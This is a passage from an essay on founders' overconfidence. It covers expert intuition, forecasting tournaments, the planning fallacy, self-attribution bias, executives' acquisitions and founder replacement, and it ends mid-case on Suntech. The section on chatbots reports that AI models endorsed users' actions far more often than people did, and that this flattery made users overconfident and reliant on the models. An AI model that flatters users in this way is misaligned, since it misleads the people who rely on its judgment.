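Klein's favourite experts included fire crew commanders, who usually thought of only one course of action, imagined how it would go, and carried it out if they saw no problem. This worked because they had seen so many fires. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could sometimes spot a dangerous infection before a blood test showed it, even though they couldn't at first explain how. Researchers who questioned them found that some of the signs they used weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the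 signs in adults.

Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he knew each candidate.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can develop good intuition when a situation contains regular patterns and they have had enough chance to learn those patterns, which usually takes a lot of practice with quick, clear feedback. How certain someone feels isn't a reliable guide to whether either condition holds.

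A founder's own company gives quick, repeated feedback on some decisions. An online shop that changes its checkout page can see within days whether more people buy, and its founder may see hundreds of such tests. Other decisions, such as whether to enter a new country, are much harder to learn from because a founder may face them only a few times. So founders can have excellent intuition about some parts of their business and poor intuition about others, without noticing which is which.

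Investing gives founders little feedback on their judgment, because a start-up can take ten years to succeed or fail, and the investors in Gompers and Mukharlyamov's data made only about six investments each. Newark's school reforms took five years to show a benefit, and detecting it required research. A severe pandemic may come once or twice in a lifetime. On subjects like these, a founder can hold a wrong opinion for decades without events correcting it.

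Feedback can also be quick and misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about a doctor, early in the twentieth century, who was famous for detecting typhoid before patients had symptoms. He felt their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease and made his predictions come true. A famous investor could be misled in a similar way. If engineers rush to join any company the investor backs, some mediocre ideas will succeed, and the investor will become more confident in their ability to spot good ones.

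These conditions apply to intuition, but people can also reason carefully from data. Although nobody could have developed an intuition for pandemics by 2015, Gates could read what epidemiologists had found. Musk could also have checked his $2 trillion figure against the budget. Slow feedback is a much stronger reason to distrust a founder's instinct about a subject far from their work than to distrust an argument whose evidence is available to check.

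### How well specialists do

The same conditions limit specialists. Philip Tetlock asked political experts for forecasts inside and outside their specialities, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Events they had called impossible, or nearly so, happened about 15% of the time, and events they had called certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better than most of the experts. Experts forecasting outside their speciality did about as well as the specialists.

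If an expert on China forecasts Russian politics about as well as an expert on Russia, a founder who reads widely might do so too, which would weaken the charge of epistemic trespassing. A fair critic would compare a founder's forecasts with those of experts, who are also often wrong, rather than with perfection.

Experts' poor forecasting record doesn't justify a founder's certainty. If people with decades of study can't forecast something well, a newcomer should be less sure of the answer. A founder who forecasts no worse than the experts should be only as confident as the experts should have been. Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything with one big idea forecast worse than those who combined many ideas and doubted themselves more. Founders who made their fortune from one big idea may find that hard to accept.

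Professionals are inconsistent as well. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, the researcher built a formula that imitated how that clinician made judgments. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time. A founder who wants to outperform specialists might therefore have a better chance using a formula than trusting instinct.

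Specialists also know a great deal that doesn't depend on forecasting. An epidemiologist who can't predict how many people will catch flu next winter may still know which drugs failed in trials. Specialists' forecasting record is the right standard when a founder disagrees with them about next year's inflation, but it has very little bearing on whether a vaccine causes autism. A founder who disagrees with them about that has to address the evidence from studies.

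In later forecasting tournaments, Tetlock and colleagues found volunteers who forecast well year after year, on subjects from elections to epidemics, often with no professional background in them. So forecasting seems to be a general skill that carries over from one field to another. Some founders presumably have it, but nobody knows whether it is more common among founders than among other clever, well-informed people.

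### A study that could settle it

No study has scored a representative group of successful founders on general forecasts. The closest anyone has come is counting Musk's predictions, and only eight of the 43 in Greenberg and Travis M.'s list were about society or Covid.

A study of whether founders' judgment carries over to other fields would not be very hard to design. Researchers could list every American technology company that went public or was sold at a profit during a 15-year period, and choose 200 of the founders at random. For comparison, they would need 200 founders of failed companies from the same industries and years, 200 hired executives, and specialists in each subject. Everyone would estimate the probabilities of the same 100 events, whose outcomes would all be known within a year. The events would involve subjects such as software industry sales, inflation, school test scores,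 disease outbreaks and the results of drug trials.

The answers should be private, so that participants aren't trying to impress customers or investors. The researchers should also measure overestimation by asking participants to guess their own scores, overplacement by asking them to guess their rank among the others, and overprecision by asking them to give ranges for some quantities.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, for which lower is better:

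$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability a person gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a founder gives 90% to each of a set of events, and 70% of them happen. The founder's score is 0.25, the same as someone who answered 50% every time. Answering 70% would have given a better score of 0.21, so overconfidence cancelled the benefit of what the founder knew.

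The biggest practical problem would be persuading founders to take part. The very richest might refuse, and those who agreed might be unusually humble or unusually sure of themselves. Offering a large donation to each participant's favourite charity could help, and researchers could compare the public records of founders who accepted with those of founders who refused. The questions would also have to be varied enough that a single recession couldn't determine a dozen answers.

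If success inflates founders' sense of what they know, successful founders should be more overconfident than failed ones, and the gap should grow as the questions get further from business. If founders have special insight, they should beat specialists on the questions where the two groups disagree most. Founders might also have more insight into their own industry than other people in it, yet be far too sure of themselves everywhere else.

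## The biases behind overconfident forecasts and investments

Founders launch products late more often than early, and their sales forecasts are too high more often than too low. Random mistakes would fall about equally in both directions. Psychologists have proposed several biases that could explain this optimism, but some of the experiments behind them have held up much better than others.

### Why plans run late

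In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum about decision-making. After a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take to finish. According to his account, quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He thought their team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

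The expert knew how long other teams had taken, but his own guess was in the same range as everyone else's. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, call this taking the inside view, which means treating a project as unique and forecasting from its details while ignoring the statistics on similar projects. The outside view starts from the base rate for similar projects. The inside view helps explain the planning fallacy, because people can know that most similar projects ran late and still expect their own to go to plan.

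The best-known experiments are in Buehler, Griffin and Ross's *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average, and took 55.5. The students also gave a date that assumed everything would go as badly as possible, and just over half of them missed even that. Still, students who expected to take longer generally did.

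Another group of students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the work ahead, and only 7% were about past experience. People become less sure that they understand a zipper when they try to explain how it works, but planning a project step by step doesn't seem to make them less sure of finishing on time.

Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment and asked some of them to think about similar work they had done before.

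| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and described how this one could go the same way | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Remembering past experience made little difference unless students also applied it to the new assignment. Applying it removed the optimism but didn't make the errors smaller, because their predictions were now too late about as often as too early. That would still help a founder, since running out of money before a launch is much worse than launching ahead of schedule.

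Students who finished late tended to give reasons that were temporary and specific to that assignment. A founder can likewise blame one late launch on a supplier's bankruptcy and the next on an engineer's departure, so neither delay seems relevant to the third launch.

The planning fallacy has replicated well. *Backward planning* cites studies that found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. But people tend to overestimate how long somebody else will take to finish a task, so a founder's critics may be too pessimistic about when a product will launch.

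### One launch, forecast both ways

Suppose a founder expects to launch a payments app in 24 weeks, with four for design, ten for building it, four for testing, four for a bank's approval and two for marketing. Each step has an 80% chance of taking as long as planned and a 20% chance of taking twice as long. The plan uses the likeliest time for every step, but if delays are independent, the chance that all five go to plan is only

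$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

Allowing for these delays raises the average to about 29 weeks. That is a better forecast, but it still includes only the steps the founder thought of.

Suppose the founder finds ten similar apps whose makers had also planned to launch in about 24 weeks. Nine took 24, 27, 31, 34, 38, 43, 48, 60 and 75 weeks, and one never launched. Two had launched by week 29, five by week 38 and eight by week 60. The founder might therefore plan for 38 weeks but raise enough money for 60.

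The other companies' delays include lawsuits, rewrites and resignations that nobody would put in a plan. The founder can still adjust for real differences. An earlier date makes sense if most of the others lost two months waiting for a bank's approval and this founder already has it, but the team's determination is a much weaker reason to choose one.

An ambitious date can still be useful as a target. When Buehler and colleagues gave students one week for the computer assignment, they finished in 4.3 days on average, compared with 9.1 days when they had two weeks. A founder can give staff an early deadline but use a later date to decide how much money to raise.

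### Forgetting the competition

Founders also tend to consider whether they can do something well, but not how many other people can. In *What competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied founders, professionals who had considered starting a company but hadn't, and participants in a market-entry experiment. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence, or lack of it, and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition.

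This bias doesn't always lead too many people to start companies. Collins describes an experiment in which Moore and colleagues varied the task's difficulty. Too many people entered when the market looked easy, and too few when it looked hard. Other market-entry experiments have also found too many entrants in easy markets, so the bias has fairly good support, at least in the laboratory.

Suppose 40 people are considering a market with room for ten companies, and each enters if they think they can build the product. If it is a simple app, 30 might enter, and 20 will fail. If it is a new kind of battery, perhaps only three will enter, leaving room for seven more. The app makers may all be right that they can build a good app, but they overlook how easy it is for everyone else.

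A founder's confidence that they can build a product is least reassuring when the product is easy to build, because rivals can probably build it too. A founder who is nervous about a very hard problem may be underestimating their chances against rivals, most of whom are also nervous.

### Choosing one's own lottery ticket

The illusion of control is the belief that one can influence outcomes that depend on chance. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people who were handed one wanted $1.96. In another of her studies, described by Clark and Wohl (2021), some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. When she offered to swap their tickets for ones in a lottery with better odds, 64% of the first group kept their ticket, compared with 32%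 of the second.

If founders think this way, merely choosing a market could make them expect to succeed in it, but the effect of choice has replicated badly. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites four experiments from 1995 that failed to reproduce it. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran 17 more experiments with 10,825 people. In one, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a number from one to six. They bet 21 cents on average whether they chose the number or got a random one.

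Klusowski and colleagues point out that people might refuse to sell a ticket because they like its picture, or because they would feel terrible if it won after they sold it. Some people also choose a ticket because they already believe it is luckier, so their confidence causes the choice rather than resulting from it.

In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. Participants learned that three boxes were equally likely to contain a dollar, then estimated the chances for each box. About 22% gave unequal chances, whether or not they had chosen a box themselves.

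These experiments leave open whether involvement over several days, as in Langer's study with the three numbers, has an effect. A founder's choices also have real effects, unlike a choice of lottery numbers. But the results are a reason to doubt that simply choosing a market makes founders confident in it, and it is more likely that they choose it because they are already confident.

Early success may be a better explanation for an illusion of control. Langer and Jane Roth had people guess 30 coin tosses and controlled how often they seemed to be right. People who won mostly near the start rated their guessing ability higher than people with the same number of wins spread evenly or bunched at the end. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance* lists a successful online replication from 2022, though the effect was smaller than expected, and another with mixed results. By analogy, a founder who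 had one success and then failed twice may feel more capable than one who failed twice before succeeding.

### Taking credit for success

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to credit good results to one's own ability and blame bad ones on luck. In *Learning to be Overconfident*, Gervais and Odean (2001) built a mathematical model of traders who must infer their ability from their results. In the model, traders take too much credit for their successes, so they become more overconfident early in their careers. With more experience, they judge their ability better.

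A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a skilled investor picks well 60% of the time, an unskilled one picks well 50% of the time, and an investor starts with even odds of being either. After $s$ good picks and $f$ bad ones, the odds of being skilled are

$$\text{odds} = 1.2^{ks} \times 0.8^{f}$$

Here 1.2 is 60% divided by 50%, 0.8 is 40% divided by 50%, and $k$ is how heavily the investor counts successes. A fair investor uses $k = 1$. If exactly half of an investor's picks turn out well, this is how likely they will think it is that they are skilled:

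| Number of picks | Fair ($k = 1$) | Successes count 10% extra ($k = 1.1$) | Successes count double ($k = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 11% | 24% | over 99% |
| 500 | nearly 0% | under 1% | nearly 100% |

In the model, the overconfidence of an investor with a slight bias grows to about 13 percentage points after 100 picks and then almost disappears. If the bias is strong, more experience makes the overconfidence worse. Founders start too few companies for such experience to cure either bias. Even traders, who get far more practice, may not learn as the model predicts. Experienced currency dealers, for instance, have proved no less overconfident than new ones.

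Company acquisitions provide some indirect evidence. Matthew Billett and Yiming Qian reported in 2008 that share prices reacted worse to chief executives' later acquisitions than to their first. Executives whose earlier deals had gone well were more likely to buy again, but share prices still reacted poorly to their later deals. Executives also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals, which suggests that they believed in those deals. This fits self-attribution, but later deals may also be worse because executives buy the best companies first.

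In *Disposed to be Overconfident*, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2025) use investor data and an experiment, and find evidence that ordinary investors learn in a biased way. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen. If they judge their skill by the gains and losses on shares they have sold, they leave out the losing shares they still own. A founder who backs ten start-ups could make the same mistake by remembering the two that sold at a profit and treating the eight struggling ones as unfinished.

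Not all the evidence supports self-attribution. A study of German stock market forecasters found that success didn't affect their confidence more than failure did. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) also argue in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* that people can become overconfident without self-attribution.

In one experiment, 410 people solved anagrams for money. Anyone who passed an easy level could take €10 and stop, or try a harder level that paid €14 for passing and €4 for failing. Passing the harder level also gave them the option to continue for up to €26. About 275 of the 357 people who passed the easy level tried the harder one, and only 85 of them passed. Without the option to continue, trying the harder level would have been worthwhile only with a 60% chance of passing, but only about 31% passed. People became overconfident faster than they learned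 their real ability. A founder whose delivery service does well in one easy city might similarly expand into harder ones too soon.

### Investors are overconfident too

Many investors are overconfident too, so they may not correct founders' optimism. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied more than 35,000 American households with accounts at a discount broker in the 1990s. Earlier research had found men more overconfident than women about money, so they used gender as a rough proxy for overconfidence. Men traded 45% more than women. Trading reduced men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72 points, mostly because of trading costs. Men may also have traded more because they enjoyed it, not only because they were overconfident.

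Venture capitalists have far more experience of judging companies than founders do, yet Andrew Zacharakis and Dean Shepherd found in 2001 that 96% of the 51 they tested were overconfident in their predictions about start-ups. Their overconfidence depended partly on the amount and type of information they had. An investor who reads another 50 pages of market research may become more certain but no more accurate.

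Founders also need only a few investors to agree with them. If each investor has an independent 5% chance of mistakenly liking a bad plan, a founder who asks 40 of them has about an 87% chance of hearing at least one yes. Investors who turn the plan down usually don't join the board, so their doubts are less likely to be raised there.

An investor may back a company as one of many long shots without sharing the founder's optimism. The founder may then take the money as confirmation that success is likely. As a result, founders' confidence often goes untested until customers see the product.

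### Practice at forecasting

The most direct cure for the planning fallacy is reference-class forecasting, which starts from the results of comparable projects, as in the launch example. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first practical use, in planning transport projects. Start-ups are harder to compare than roads, because there may be no record of similar products and founders can choose flattering examples. Choosing the comparison companies before looking up their results would make flattering choices harder.

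Another method is calibration training, in which people make many forecasts and find out how often they were right. In 1992, J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker described an example at the oil company Shell. When newly hired geologists gave wells a 40% chance of containing oil, only one or two in ten did. Shell had them estimate the chances for old wells and then told them what the drilling had found. Eventually, about four in ten of the wells they rated at 40% produced oil.

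Training can help with political questions too. In Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, volunteers who received about an hour of training in probability scored 6% to 11% better than untrained volunteers, a modest improvement for so little training.

Shell's geologists may have learned more than the Utah business owners did from their monthly reminders because the geologists could practise on many old wells at once. An owner got only one new result a month, and had time to think of an excuse for it. Founders could likewise practise on many past launches by other companies. They would also find it harder to blame bad luck for errors about companies they had no part in.

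### Teaching founders to test their ideas

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on changing founders' decisions. It reports four randomized trials with 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. All the firms took a free business course covering the same tools, such as customer interviews and surveys. Instructors taught half of the firms to use these tools as a scientist might, by writing down a theory of why the business should work, deriving predictions from it, testing them and changing their minds if the predictions failed.

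A founder in London who sold consumer electronics had a theory that customers didn't care about technical details and only wanted to solve a particular problem. He tested it by advertising some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and others as ordinary products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

Camuffo and colleagues followed the firms for up to 16 months, and found these differences between firms with the scientific training and the rest:

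| Result | Effect of the scientific training |
|---|---|
| Gave up the project | 9.8 percentage points more likely |
| Made one major change to the product or its intended customers | 8.3 points more likely |
| Made more than two such changes | 3.7 points less likely |
| Total revenue | €6,999 higher on average |

The training's effect on quitting is the most convincing. Trained founders were more likely to quit in all four trials, though the difference was small and uncertain in the original trial, which had only 116 firms. They also quit about 2.7 weeks earlier. This is what one would expect if the training made them less overconfident, but the trials didn't measure whether founders' confidence matched their accuracy, and some founders may have abandoned good ideas.

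The original trial also found that the training led firms to make more major changes, but the three later trials didn't replicate this. Across all four, the average number of changes was about the same in both groups, but founders with the training were more likely to make exactly one change and less likely to keep changing direction.

The revenue result is much less certain. Most firms earned little or nothing, while one took in nearly €1.5 million. With about 380 firms in each group, that one firm would raise its group's average by about €3,900, more than half the effect. Taken separately, only one of the four trials showed a statistically significant difference.

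These founders were mostly beginners. A billionaire who has ignored good advice before and succeeded might be harder to teach, but could also afford far better tests.

### Asking a chatbot

Founders can now get a second opinion from an AI chatbot in seconds. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) reviews 112 articles on generative AI tools, many of them about work other than entrepreneurship. It cites a survey in which 47% of people who founded businesses in 2024 used generative AI.

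Chatbots can be useful for judging business plans. In one study, their ratings were positively correlated with those of experienced investors. In another, their evaluations distinguished start-ups that went on to raise money from those that didn't. But start-ups that raise money can still fail, and an AI model that has learned to match investors' ratings may repeat their mistakes. Chatbots may be more helpful for testing ideas cheaply. A study of nine start-ups found that AI lowered the cost of experiments and let founders run several at once.

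AI tools can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Lu and colleagues describe a problem-solving experiment in which participants accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers as correct. A neat table and a confident tone can make a weak argument look like careful analysis. People may also perform better with AI's help and then overestimate what they could do alone.

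Flattery from AI is a particular danger for founders. In a 2026 study, 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments, flattering AI made people more convinced that they were right and more inclined to trust and rely on it. Newer models may flatter less, but founders can also invite flattery by the way they phrase their questions. Someone who asks "Why will my sleep app for college students succeed?" will probably get reasons why it will succeed. It would be better to ask what happened to ten similar apps, and then check that all ten exist.

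## How overconfidence changes founders' decisions

Founders' overoptimistic forecasts do harm mainly when founders act on them, such as when deciding whether to drop an idea, hand the company to someone else, build a factory, buy a rival or take a job in government. Most research on these decisions is about inventors or the heads of large companies, so it mainly shows how overconfident people behave in positions similar to a founder's.

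### Carrying on after being told to stop

A Canadian agency evaluates inventions and advises some inventors to give up. Its negative evaluations are usually right. Daniel Kahneman writes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that only five of 411 inventions with the lowest grade reached the market, and none of those five succeeded.

Many inventors continue with a project after being advised to quit. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* reports that 29% of inventors given this advice kept spending money on their project and 51% kept spending time on it.

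The inventors were more optimistic than the general population and more overconfident about their own judgment. After the advice, optimists spent $2,660 for every $1,000 that pessimists spent, while overconfidence in judgment made no difference. Adomdza, in *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, also found that optimism mattered and overconfidence didn't. So people seem to persist more because they overrate their chances than because they are too sure of their judgment.

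Inventors who had spent more before the advice also spent more after it. This could be the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it, but it can also be sensible if the earlier spending paid for most of the work. A 1% chance of earning $200,000 is worth $2,000, so an inventor with that chance should spend another $1,000 to finish the invention, but not another $10,000.

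Adomdza found that the more time people had invested, the more they discounted the experts' advice. Some probably knew more about their invention than the experts, but given how the 411 turned out, most can't have known anything that helped.

Founders have a reason to persist that these inventors lacked, because the agency was judging a particular device, whereas a start-up can change its product. In the model of Howes and colleagues, persistence is worthwhile because the next version might be better. A founder who spends another year on the version that experts rejected doesn't get that benefit.

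### Staying in charge

A founder whose idea works has to decide whether to keep running the company. Managing 500 people takes different skills from writing the first version of a product. Founders who overrate themselves as managers will be slow to hand the job to someone better, and sometimes their investors replace them.

In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) studied how venture-backed companies perform after replacing a founder. In a simple comparison, these companies did worse than the others, but investors are more likely to replace a founder when the company is already in trouble.

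Comparing companies that replaced their founders with those that kept them can be misleading, because investors may replace founders more often at struggling companies. Suppose there are 100 struggling companies and 100 healthy ones, and replacing the founder raises the chance of success from 10% to 15% at a struggling company and from 40% to 45% at a healthy one. If investors replace the founders of 80 struggling companies and ten healthy ones, about 18% of the companies with a new boss will succeed, compared with 35% of those that kept their founder. Replacement would look harmful even though it improved the chances of every company that did it.

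Ewens and Marx avoided this problem by using changes to the law on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to work for a competitor. Fourteen states changed these laws between 1995 and 2016, which made it easier or harder for start-ups to hire experienced executives from other companies. The changes were unrelated to how well any particular start-up was doing. When Ewens and Marx looked only at the differences in founder replacement that the law changes could explain, the result reversed, and replacing founders improved performance.

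This estimate covers start-ups where the supply of outside executives determined whether the founder was replaced, so it is little evidence about founders whom no board would consider replacing. Non-compete laws might also affect start-ups in other ways, such as by making it easier for their engineers to leave. And a founder can be the wrong person for the job without being overconfident, so the study shows only that many founders stay when they shouldn't.

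### What executives do with their options

Chief executives rarely agree to take psychological tests, so Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied executives' personal financial decisions. Their measure of overconfidence, which Lee and colleagues later adapted for founders, is based on the stock options that companies give their executives. These options usually last ten years, and executives can exercise all of them after four.

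An ordinary investor who owned such an option would generally do best to wait, because the shares might rise further. Executives have more reason to cash in early, because they aren't allowed to sell the options or offset the risk by betting against their own company's shares.

Malmendier and Tate (*Who Makes Acquisitions?*, 2007) classify executives as overconfident if they ever kept a stock option until its final year even though the shares were already at least 40% above the exercise price. For an option to buy at $20, that means a share price of $28 or more. The 40% comes from a model of a fairly cautious person with two-thirds of their wealth in the company. The exact figure hardly matters, because the typical option held this long entered its final year with the shares 253% above the exercise price, or about $71 in this example.

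The data cover 394 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. To be included, a company had to appear at least four times on Forbes magazine's lists of the largest companies, which leaves out most young technology companies. Wayne Huizenga of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, held his stock options until their final year and made seven acquisitions in seven years. J. Willard Marriott of the Marriott hotel company never held an option that long and bought no companies in 15 years.

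### Spending the company's money

Overconfident executives tend to think that investors undervalue their company, which makes them reluctant to raise money by selling shares. As a result, they don't always invest too much.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and its founder thinks they are worth $150. Raising $100 million means selling a million shares that the founder thinks are worth $150 million. The founder sees that as a $50 million loss, so they might turn down a project that would make a $30 million profit. If the company already had $100 million in cash, the founder might spend it on a project that they expect to return $120 million but that will return only $90 million.

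In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) found that overconfident executives' investment followed their company's cash flow more closely than other executives' did, especially in companies that depended on selling shares to raise money. However, Kaplan and colleagues found that less able executives also invest this way, so poor management may explain some of the pattern.

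If founders behave like these executives, overconfidence is riskiest just after a founder raises a lot of money, when they can start the next project without having to ask outsiders whether it is worth it.

*Who Makes Acquisitions?* found that overconfident executives were also more likely to buy other companies. They bought at least one in 16.3% of the years they were in charge, compared with 10.6% for other executives, and their odds of buying were 65% higher. The gap was widest in companies with plenty of cash and for purchases outside the company's own industry, but it may have been wider in those cases by chance.

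Investors reacted worse to acquisitions by overconfident executives. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell 0.90% on average if an overconfident executive was in charge, and 0.12% otherwise. For a company worth $10 billion, those are losses of $90 million and $12 million. The gap widened to about 1.1 percentage points after Malmendier and Tate accounted for other features of the deal and the company. These figures reflect investors' views at the time, and some of the deals may have worked out well.

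In a 1981 letter, Warren Buffett compared overconfident buyers of companies to princesses who think their kiss will turn a toad into a prince, and said he had seen "many kisses but very few miracles".

### Do these executives know something?

An executive who holds on to options may simply know that the company is about to do well. A good reason to buy another company could also be a good reason to expect the buyer's shares to rise.

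If that were the explanation, holding the options should have paid. Malmendier and Tate found that, on average, the executives would have done slightly better by using the options a year earlier and putting the money in a stock-market index, though the difference was small enough to be chance. They would also have done better by doing this two to five years earlier.

An average could hide a few executives who did have good information, and perhaps those were the ones buying companies. So Malmendier and Tate separated the executives who had usually gained by waiting from those who hadn't. Only the ones who would have done better to sell were clearly more likely than other executives to buy companies. (The difference between the two groups was itself uncertain.)

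They also found that executives who had held such options still bought companies more often after the options expired. It's hard to see how inside knowledge of a deal could explain holding an option that expired before it. Investors reacted even worse to these later deals.

Other explanations don't fit well either. The overconfident executives tended to avoid paying for acquisitions with shares, and enjoying risk would have given them no special reason to do that. Most of them hadn't forgotten about their options, since more than two-thirds had made other trades in their own portfolios in the previous two years. Journalists were also more likely to describe these executives as confident or optimistic, and a measure based on press descriptions gave similar results.

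I find the tests convincing about the group but much less useful for judging one founder, who may keep shares or options to keep control. Founders who held most of their Amazon or Nvidia shares for decades would count as overconfident under a similar rule, yet holding them made those founders enormously rich.

### Fame and outside work

Success brings founders invitations to write books, sit on other companies' boards and advise presidents. In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2009) studied what happened after chief executives won awards from major national media organizations.

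Chief executives usually win awards after an unusually good run, so their companies would probably do less well afterwards even if the award changed nothing. Malmendier and Tate therefore compared each winner with a chief executive who hadn't won but had been about equally likely to, judging by the company's record and other characteristics.

After chief executives won awards, their companies did worse than the others, both in the stock market and in their ordinary business. The winners' pay rose, and they were more likely to manipulate reported earnings. They also spent more time on books and outside boards, which left less time to run their companies. By contrast, investors who unexpectedly made the Midas List did better afterwards, perhaps because good start-ups came to them, while the chief executives still had the same companies to run.

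This is some of the best evidence that acclaim changes how leaders behave, since the two groups looked alike beforehand. But the study didn't measure confidence. The winners may have become more confident, or just busier and harder to say no to. Companies whose shareholders had strong rights didn't decline after their chief executive won.

### Where overconfidence pays

Companies with overconfident chief executives tend to innovate more. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012) used the same kind of measure on data from 1993 to 2003. They found that these companies spent more on research, obtained more patents and received more citations for them. The companies also got more patents and citations for the same research spending. The results held when the researchers excluded recently appointed executives, so the main explanation probably isn't that innovative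 companies choose confident bosses.

Companies with overconfident CEOs were more innovative only in innovative industries, where most technology founders work. In a 2010 draft of *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh also found that these companies had more volatile share prices, but no lower sales, profitability or market valuations. Patents don't necessarily bring profits, but the extra risk doesn't seem to have cost shareholders much.

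Why would the same trait help with research and hurt with acquisitions? Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that most managers are too cautious. Take a research project that costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of earning $80 million. It is worth $16 million on average, but an executive who fears for their job may turn it down because it will probably fail. An overconfident executive who thinks the chance is 40% will go ahead. The belief is false but the decision is good for shareholders, who own pieces of many companies and can afford a failure. (If the real chance were 10% and the executive thought it was 20%, the same boldness would lose $2 million on average.)

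An acquisition, unlike a research project, has a seller who can raise the price when the buyer is too optimistic. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion on its own and $1.1 billion under a new owner, but the buyer believes it will be worth $1.3 billion. A seller who holds out for $1.25 billion will probably get it, and the buyer will lose $150 million while expecting to gain $50 million.

Companies that founders still run have also done well. Fahlenbrach (2009) studied 2,327 large American companies between 1992 and 2002 in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*. Founders ran 361 of them for at least part of that time. These founder-led companies spent up to 22% more on research than the others, and up to 38% more on things such as buildings and equipment. An equal investment in each founder-led company from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a standard benchmark by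 8.3% a year. After allowing for industry, company age, the founder's stake and many other differences, the advantage was 4.4% a year, which compounds to about 54% over ten years.

The large returns on founder-led companies' shares are surprising even if founders are excellent managers. Investors could see who ran each company, so share prices should already have reflected the founders' skill. Fahlenbrach considered several explanations for the returns and found little that could account for their size. An earlier study of 47 founder-led companies from 1980 to 1991 found no overall effect from having a founder in charge.

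Founders may also stay longer when they expect the company to do well. To account for this, Fahlenbrach used two facts that help predict whether a founder is still in charge but shouldn't affect current decisions: whether the company was named after the founder when it went public, and whether it was founded before 1940. He made this adjustment for spending and valuation but not for stock returns, so the returns are weaker evidence that founders caused the difference.

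The founders he studied also differed from Malmendier and Tate's overconfident executives in how they bought companies. They tended to make acquisitions closer to their existing business, and he found no sign that investors disliked these deals. This is a reason not to assume that every founder is like Huizenga.

### Good founders and good replacements

Founder-led companies doing well and companies benefiting from replacing their founders can both be true, because the two findings come from different kinds of companies. Fahlenbrach studied large public companies whose founders were still in charge, while Ewens and Marx studied young companies whose investors were still deciding which founders to keep.

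Suppose 30 of 100 founders can run a large company well. Investors keep those 30 and replace 60 of the other 70, and half of the replacements are good. As a result, 30 companies have a good boss instead of a bad one. But 75% of the remaining founders are good, compared with 50% of the replacements, so founder-led companies will still do better on average. An investor who read only Fahlenbrach might conclude that founders should never be replaced, which would leave those 60 bad managers in place.

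The findings on innovation are also consistent with this, because a founder can be excellent at backing new technology and poor at everything else a chief executive does. Neither Fahlenbrach nor Ewens and Marx measured overconfidence, so the founders they studied may have succeeded because of it or despite it.

### Suntech's silicon

Shi Zhengrong was an expert on solar cells who earned his doctorate in Australia. In 2001 he founded the panel maker Suntech in Wuxi, China, and he became one of China's richest people after the company listed in New York in 2005. Suntech later became the world's largest maker of solar panels.

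Suntech's solar panels needed purified silicon, which was running short. In 2006 Suntech signed a ten-year contract worth $5 billion to $6 billion with the American supplier MEMC. The contract's average annual value was about equal to Suntech's revenue in 2006. As the market price of silicon climbed, passing $400 a kilogram in 2008, Suntech signed more long contracts and bought stakes in suppliers. Prices under the long contracts were far lower than the market price, so the contracts looked like bargains.

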